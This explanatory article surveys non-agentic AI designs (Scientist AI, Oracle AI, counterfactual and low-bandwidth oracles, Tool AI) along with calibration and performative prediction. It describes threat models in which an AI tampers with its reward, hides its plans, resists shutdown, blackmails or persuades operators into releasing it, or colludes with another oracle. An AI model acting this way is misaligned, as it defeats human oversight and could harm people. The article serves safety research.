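# Non-agentic AI that answers questions with calibrated confidence and explanations

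## What a question-answering AI without goals is meant to be

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions without choosing its outputs to bring about some outcome. If a doctor asks such a system whether a new drug will treat a lung disease, it gives a probability and its reasons, and does nothing more. An agent with the same knowledge might go on to order the compound, book a laboratory and write to the regulator. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012 under the name Oracle AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed its fullest current form, Scientist AI, with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is now building it.

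### Why goals look like the dangerous part

The argument for leaving goals out starts from how developers make language models. In pretraining, they run the model over huge amounts of human-written text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word, and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next in the text. The result is a text predictor that can continue any opening the way some human writer plausibly would have.

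In reinforcement learning, the model then produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and human raters or an automatic check assign a reward to each. Training adjusts the same numbers so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The model is now trained to get results rather than to match text, and it can become more likely to do whatever was rewarded, whether or not its developers meant to reward it. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the International AI Safety Report, capability gains increasingly come from this kind of refinement after pretraining.

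Bengio and colleagues think either stage of training can produce a dangerous agent. The people who wrote the training text had goals, and some of them lied to reach them, so a good predictor of human text can also continue a text as a liar would. They compare reinforcement learning to training a bear cub, which learns tricks to get fish from its trainer but can simply take the fish once it is grown. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a system able to overwrite that number would collect more reward than it could by working honestly. Since people would stop this, the system would maximise its reward by also hiding the plan and making sure nobody can switch it off. Staying in operation also helps with nearly any other goal, so they expect self-preservation to emerge even when nobody asked for it.

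The tampering argument relies on a mathematical result about optimal behaviour, but real networks are not optimal. In early 2025 its proponents could cite only weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios, so they appeal to the precautionary principle, on the grounds that the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They also expect the problem to grow as AI becomes more capable, because a stronger planner finds more of the gaps between the goal its developers wrote down and the one they intended.

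### The three pillars of agency

To say what a safer system would lack, Bengio and colleagues break agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails, query databases and run code.

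Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes in the world over others, all else being equal, and to act accordingly. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data does not, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one class double weight. For example, a spam filter penalised twice as heavily for missing spam as for discarding a real email will lean towards "spam" more than the evidence supports. A language model that has only been pretrained also has no goals by this standard, but a prompt can make it write as someone who does, and reinforcement learning can give it goals.

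Intelligence, finally, covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

The proposal rests on the claim that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together. Eliminating any one of them "would be sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk", according to the proposal. A highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot act on the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular end. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, aims to remove goal-directedness altogether, and narrows affordances as a second line of defence. The 2026 overview is slightly more cautious, saying that removing one of the three "substantially reduces" the risks.

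This argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on such a system. The affordances pillar is weak because an AI that answers questions always has some affordances, since people read its answers and act on them. Bengio and colleagues accept that even a sandboxed system can act through its operators. The argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals, but goals can be reintroduced from outside. A few lines of ordinary code could repeatedly query the system about what an agent would do next, carry out each answer and feed back the result. The combination would then behave as an agent, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, since a correct answer about how to build a weapon can cause harm even if the AI stays under human control.

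### Confidence and calibration

The proposed systems would give a confidence level and an explanation along with their answers. The confidence level is meant to help a person or an automatic check decide when to rely on an answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure whether something is in the road, and a diagnostic system, which should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. A guardrail applies the same idea to safety by blocking an action when its estimated probability of harm is above some limit.

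This design works only if the AI's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often statements given that confidence are true. Of 100 statements to which a calibrated system gives 80%, about 80 should be true. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence, the gap is ten points. If it also gets 24 of 40 right at 60% confidence, that gap is zero, and the expected calibration error is six points.

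A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day, which is the base rate (the overall frequency of rain). Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The paper adds a third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated but still distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

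Scoring rules distinguish these forecasters by assigning a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better in both cases.

| Forecast on wet / dry days | Calibration penalty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
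|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |

The badly calibrated forecaster gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one who knows nothing about the pattern. Foster and Hart explain this by splitting the score into a calibration penalty and refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that got the same forecast. Refinement is zero for the forecaster who says 75% and 25%, and 0.25 for the one who always says 50%. A calibration penalty is fairly easy to repair by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast, but this doesn't add any knowledge of the weather. The repair also needs a track record, which a safety check that estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster will not have.

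These two rules also make honesty the best policy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes a probability p gets the lowest expected penalty by stating p, and only by stating p. For the Brier score the expected penalty of stating q works out as

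p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. If a football pundit believes a team has an 80% chance of winning, saying so gives an average penalty of 0.16. Saying 60% to avoid looking foolish raises it to 0.20, as does declaring the win certain. Under the logarithmic rule, the average penalty is 0.50 for saying 80%, 0.59 for saying 60% and infinite for declaring the win certain.

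Marking answers right or wrong has no such effect. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this scheme as proper but not strictly proper, because the score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. The pundit would score equally well with 51%, 80% or 99%. Even a strictly proper rule depends on the assumption that stating the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which is safe for rain but less so for elections.

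The logarithmic score is also the loss that developers minimise in pretraining, where it is usually called cross-entropy. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards honest probabilities, but they are probabilities about which word comes next. Bengio and colleagues stress that careful calibration of this kind does not rule out deception or bias. How often people write "AI will never surpass humans" differs from the chance that it is true. Minimising this loss also does not always produce calibrated probabilities in practice, since Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers trained on it were overconfident.

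### Chance, missing data and missing computation

A reader can't tell from a bare "50%" what kind of uncertainty lies behind it, or whether more data would help. If a coin is known to be fair, 50% is the best forecast anyone can give for the next toss. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. Foster and Hart note that if rain really were such a coin toss, no forecaster could get a long-run Brier score below 0.25. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet, 50% may also be a sensible answer, but a few hundred tosses would allow a better one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data.

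Some uncertainty can be resolved without observing anything new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Anyone who has not worked it out should give each answer a probability of about 50%, and can improve on that only by calculating more. Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for something closely related, the error that remains in a neural network's probabilities due to too little computing power for training, rather than too little information about the world.

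Standard probability theory does not allow for this last kind. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every truth of arithmetic, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes) would have to be as sure of the true answer about that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. No machine with finite computing power can do this. Scientist AI is meant to average its predictions over all plausible theories, weighted by their Bayesian probability, but any real computer can only approximate that average, and the error in the approximation must also be estimated.

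Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to tell apart than to define. In the town where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% could sincerely attribute the uncertainty to chance, having missed a simple pattern. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine-learning researchers use these two words for several distinct quantities. The usual method calculates the "aleatoric" part of the uncertainty from the model's current beliefs. With limited data, that figure is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be far off. A system's report that a question comes down to chance is therefore a prediction that can be wrong.

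### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation lets someone inspect why the system gave an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes that people hope explanations will help them catch errors and bias and decide whether to rely on the output. In the Scientist AI proposal, a user could pick any step of a justification and ask for the reasons behind it, much as scientists question each other's results in peer review.

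Whether this helps depends on the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to keep distinct in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge trusts the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

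A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg don't explain how the system would know which answers were wrong, but the logic holds. Sun accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps people do their task, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

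Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Researchers instead intervene on the model, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the answer changes, as it should if those words mattered. Such tests can more easily show that an explanation is unfaithful than prove that it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read also leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. They also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, and this applies to every design that promises explanations by construction.

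Scientist AI promises explanations in two senses. The system is supposed to explain events in the world by proposing their causes, and also to let people see why it gave the answer it did. It could succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, it might correctly explain how corrosion brought down a bridge, even though the wording of the question determined its answer. An engineer who checked the explanation against the wreckage would find nothing wrong with it, but still wouldn't know how the system would answer if the question were worded differently.

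## Oracle AI, a contained system that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They try to make AI safe mainly by limiting what it can do. They allow for a system far more intelligent than people, with goals that may be flawed in ways its builders have missed. Their oracle can therefore be an agent, and most of their proposal is about containing it.

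### The box

The simplest limits are physical. The builders isolate the computer, with no network connection or machinery to control, and let it communicate only by text. They can also withhold information about the people who question it, and reset it to an earlier state after each answer so that it can't study them or spread a plan over many conversations. Much of this makes the oracle less useful. Without information about how people behave, it can't predict how an epidemic will spread, but that information also teaches it something about how to influence its questioners.

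Other limits target the oracle's motivation. Builders could give it rules, but a rule such as "stay in the box" is hard to word tightly enough, since an oracle could arguably obey it while persuading someone to run a copy elsewhere. They could reward it for good answers, but then it has a reason to seize control of the reward. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider making the oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers, so that it answers as if someone would erase each answer unread. Armstrong later developed this idea into a full design, the counterfactual oracle.

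They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. A person has to read each answer and decide whether to act on it, which can stop a harmful plan, but the person may decide wrongly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, draw on the earlier paper for ways an oracle could get released. It could feign benevolence, offer bribes, blackmail its operators, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. A company might need little persuasion to connect its oracle to the internet if doing so would earn it more money.

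### What text alone can do

An answer affects the world whenever someone believes it or acts on it. If a chemist asks how to make a new polymer and follows the recipe, the oracle has in effect made the polymer through the chemist, along with any by-product the recipe didn't mention. The chemist might catch the omission in a simple case, but people would mostly consult a superhuman oracle about things they can't work out for themselves.

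An oracle could also use its answers to change its readers' minds. In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rourke could cite only informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it. These attempts succeeded surprisingly often. The evidence on persuasion in general is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

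The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of random online workers, who competed for £10 bonuses. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Of these, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

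| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points above control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a 1,154-person tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

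The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

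These results are evidence that AI models can persuade people, but the researchers had instructed them to, so the results don't show that a system would try to persuade someone who asks it a plain question. The effects also faded. The AI's effect on opinion dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Shifting a stranger's view of a policy is presumably easier than getting a forewarned engineer to break a security rule. But an oracle would need to succeed only once, and its operators might talk to it every day for years.

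### A forecast that causes a bank run

An oracle can also do damage with an answer that is perfectly accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

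f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is a fixed point if it is still correct after people read it, meaning that f(p) = p. This happens only when one of the three brackets is zero, so the only fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better) for several forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Average Brier score |
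|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run are both honest and have the same score, even though the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. The score depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether anyone wants it. Checking calibration wouldn't help either. If the newspaper published 90% for a hundred such banks, about 90 would suffer runs and its record would look perfect.

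The oracle gets the best score by forecasting that a run is certain, even though this forecast raises the real chance to only 94.6%. The gain from a more predictable outcome outweighs the penalty for overstating the chance. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for false certainty, but this only reduces the problem. The best forecast is then about 97%, when the real chance would be about 94%. An oracle that chose forecasts only to maximize its score would therefore cause the run, even if it had no goal of making the bank fail.

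Other scoring formulas have this problem too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where only one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, excluding forecasts that give any outcome zero probability. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring list of probabilities was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true list.

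A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designers like. But errors near some probabilities then matter exponentially more than equal errors near others, so a model trained this way might forecast badly where errors matter little. The rule would also still favour one end of the range, either 10% or 90% in the bank example. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

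### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's main example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, and predictions of where crime will happen change where the police go.

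Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that are the same when predictions don't affect the outcome. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error once its influence on the data is counted. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For instance, the probability of heads could be 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast. The stable forecast is then 75%, which exactly matches the resulting probability of heads. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This false forecast has a slightly better Brier score, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin less random.

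Which of these a system learns depends on how its developers train it. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the frequency of runs observed after the previous forecast. A forecast that starts at 59% falls to 10%, while one that starts at 61% rises to 90%. No step rewards the AI for causing a run, since each update takes the outcomes as given. Oesterheld and colleagues think such training is likely to be safer for this reason, and because it leads to honest forecasts. But a two-point difference in the starting forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

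Later work strengthened the link between calibration and stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a model is performatively stable if it stays calibrated, under a broad enough set of tests, on the outcomes it brings about. This helps a lender that wants reliable forecasts. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field as a whole looks for models that do well on the data they induce. An oracle's builders have the further worry that it might do well by making the world easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that attempts to do this could be very dangerous even if no forecast fulfills itself.

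### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two remedies, and they start from the worst case. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape, and at least one possible answer that would free it. Their counterfactual oracle is meant to make that answer worthless to it. The operators ask about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months, and then follow these steps:

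1. The oracle produces its answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the draw erases it, no person ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true share price, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle that score as its reward.
4. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

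The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. An answer that tricks its readers gains the oracle nothing, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. The oracle can increase its reward only by better estimating what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the design as a causal diagram. The state of the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

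Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 20% if the newspaper prints no forecast. A counterfactual oracle answers 20% and has no incentive to answer 90% or 100% instead. But printing that forecast lowers the chance to 15.8%, so the oracle's answer is correct only for the case where no forecast is printed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed base profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company with a base profit of 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the actual profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling, but training did not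 reward the network for finding it.

The design has several drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the operators erase one in a hundred, they must ask about a hundred questions to get one training example. They also lose those answers, some of which they may have needed. And the automatic system must be able to score an answer that nobody has acted on. It can score a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment anyway after the answer is erased. Explanations are even harder to score, since a machine can look up a share price but can't easily check an account of why it fell.

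Sometimes people want to know what would happen if no one read the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that a warning about a future risk should make itself false, because people who read it can prevent the harm. A counterfactual oracle suits such warnings because it is not penalized when people heed them. It is much less suited to forecasting what will happen after a government publishes the forecast. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. This would avoid discarding real answers, but it would make safety depend more on that model.

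One objection is that the oracle could aim its answer at the automatic system, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. Armstrong and O'Rourke have to assume that no answer can do this. If the operators put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, the first can anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Together, the two could then produce a self-fulfilling forecast, so the operators must not ask again. The same could happen if two companies ran separate counterfactual oracles and erased their answers at different times.

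The argument also requires the oracle to have no goal except its reward. If training instead produced a system with goals for what happens after people read its answer, a reward of zero would not deter it. Even an oracle with no incentive to influence people still influences them through its answers. If the chance of a run on a weak bank is 70% without a forecast, publishing an honest forecast of 70% on the front page raises it to 71.8%. The current Scientist AI design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes a guardrail that checks the release of an answer as an action in itself.

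### The low-bandwidth oracle

People can read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, but it must choose each answer from a short list. The operators write the list and make sure that no answer on it could lead to an escape. After the oracle picks one, the operators act on it, observe the result and give the oracle its reward. For example, they might list 11 companies and ask which share price will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on the chosen share's rank, with 1 for the best, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst. The reward must depend on that one answer alone, because an oracle that also optimised for later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

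Because people see the answers, this oracle can handle questions that no automatic system could score. For example, a funder who wants to know which research project is most promising can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective, but the funder has to pay for the extra project every time.

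The larger drawback is how little the oracle can express. A five-bit answer allows 32 possibilities, which is enough to state a probability to within a couple of percentage points but not to give reasons, so the oracle could be calibrated without being able to explain itself. Splitting a longer answer between oracles can undo the protection. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, the operators might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

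Nobody knows how long a message has to be before it is dangerous. The persuasion experiments suggest that limiting an oracle to messages of ordinary human length would not be enough. With messages of about 55 words, the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. But those conversations ran to about six messages from each side, while a low-bandwidth oracle would send one.

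Even a one-bit answer can cause harm if the question is badly chosen. Suppose the newspaper asks only whether there will be a run on the bank, and readers take "yes" to mean a 100% chance and "no" to mean 0%. By the earlier formula, "yes" would be right 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9% of the time. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore say "yes" and probably cause a run, although the chance would have been only 20% if it had said nothing. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The operators could recognise such questions only by predicting, without the oracle's help, how people will react to each answer.

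## Tool AI and the pressure to turn it into an agent

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had to contain their oracle because it might have goals of its own. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an advanced AI needn't have any. He criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of superhuman AI, for seeming to assume that such an AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool instead, an idea now known as Tool AI.

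### A map service for other decisions

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores many routes by things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The software plans routes far better than the driver can, but it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere.

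Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions, which a reader reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both programs begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person the action, its likely results and the other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

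He believed that nearly all modern software allowed this separation. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligence has to list and score possible actions before taking one. A tool might still misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

Some people objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work from a fixed set of data, identify what further data would help and why, and leave people to collect it. He also hoped that people could use a tool to find out what an agent with a given goal would do before they built one.

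### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, accepted that a tool might be the right design but denied that it was obviously safe. Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a few lines of code that predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome and report the best action. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that this leaves four hard parts unexplained: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan.

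Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and for harder problems nobody could check every option. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A tool that beats people at such problems has to invent new methods, so its suggestions will depend on how it searches for options as well as how it scores them.

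Explaining a plan can be just as hard. The chess computer Deep Blue chose a move by searching billions of possible continuations, which no person can read through. Programmers might therefore require plans that the user can understand, but the tool would then be choosing what to tell people according to its effect on them. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, someone asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that they will soon die whatever they do. The person despairs and kills themselves, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

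This can happen only if the tool chooses its answers based on the effects of giving them, which already makes it an agent. Karnofsky meant the tool to score the user's possible actions, not its own answers. But as a comment below the repost of his argument noted, his sketch leaves unclear whether the tool predicts the effects of the actions or of the answers. For example, a map service could predict how long a journey will take if the driver follows a certain route, or how long it will take if the app displays that route. The second prediction includes the display's effect on the driver, so a tool that scored its displays this way might do better by exaggerating a traffic jam. Removing the command to act therefore isn't enough to make a system non-agentic, because the way it chooses answers can still favour an outcome.

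Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally develops into tools. A computer reallocates its memory without human approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers usually leave people out when the drawbacks of asking them outweigh the benefit of their advice.

### Why users prefer agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* builds on this drawback to argue more broadly that advice is only a substitute for the result people want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination and would rather not drive at all. A company that sells the result therefore has an advantage over one that sells advice.

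The advantage grows as AI gets faster, an effect described by Amdahl's law in computing. Suppose an AI spends 54 minutes on a task and a person spends six minutes checking it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes about half a minute, but the whole task still takes six and a half minutes, 92% of which is checking. Removing the check would then make the task about twelve times faster.

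The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly help prepare opening moves. A person who approves every suggestion from a tool they can't second-guess is likewise a weak safeguard.

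Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to continue. As of late 2026 this prediction has held up well, since companies sell software agents widely and many people use them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the same explanation, that agentic AI makes business sense and users want it.

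A tool can become an agent without anyone setting out to build one. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once the answers were reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Making this work had taken long experience and many errors, and the programs still caused surprises.

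By Branwen's account, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Karnofsky's picture of tool AI fitted the chatbots of the early 2020s fairly well, since they mostly produced text and left people to act on it. The market for agents shows that people will pay to have things done for them, but they may still want answers too, and some valuable uses of AI may not need an agent.

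### Whether acting makes a system better at answering

Branwen's other argument is a bigger problem for non-agentic AI, because it implies that even its answers would be worse than an agent's. An agent can always choose to just answer, so the best agent should answer at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen expects agents to answer better because they can choose what to compute, what to look up and which data to learn from.

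Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a seal fails at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests. If the engineer instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, every result halves the range and ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, narrowing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random tests, but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

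Branwen finds similar choices throughout machine learning. Many neural networks use a method called attention to give more weight to the relevant parts of their input, and some spend longer computing on harder questions. Other systems choose their own training examples or help design new networks. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, with a reward for winning, and exploring positions that were never in the human games.

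But these choices differ a lot in how they could affect the world. Attention only selects information within a calculation, and language models that only predict text use it too. The rule for testing the seal doesn't favor any particular failure temperature. A tool could recommend each temperature and leave the engineer to run the test, as Karnofsky suggested, and the engineer would still need only ten tests. Bengio and colleagues similarly claim that probabilistic predictions can guide the design of scientific experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. The main drawback would be the time spent waiting for people.

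AlphaGo is harder to dismiss, because the reward for winning gave it abilities that it could not have learned from its human examples. The heise online article on the International AI Safety Report also supports Branwen, as it attributes a growing share of capability gains to refinement after pretraining. If the best answers come from training systems to get results, a developer who refuses to do this will have a weaker product. But companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue this kind of training, so we can't infer from their success how far an equally determined effort without it would have got.

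### The October 2026 mathematics release

The strongest recent evidence of what an AI can do by only answering questions comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The announcement covered 722 manuscripts, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them a day later.

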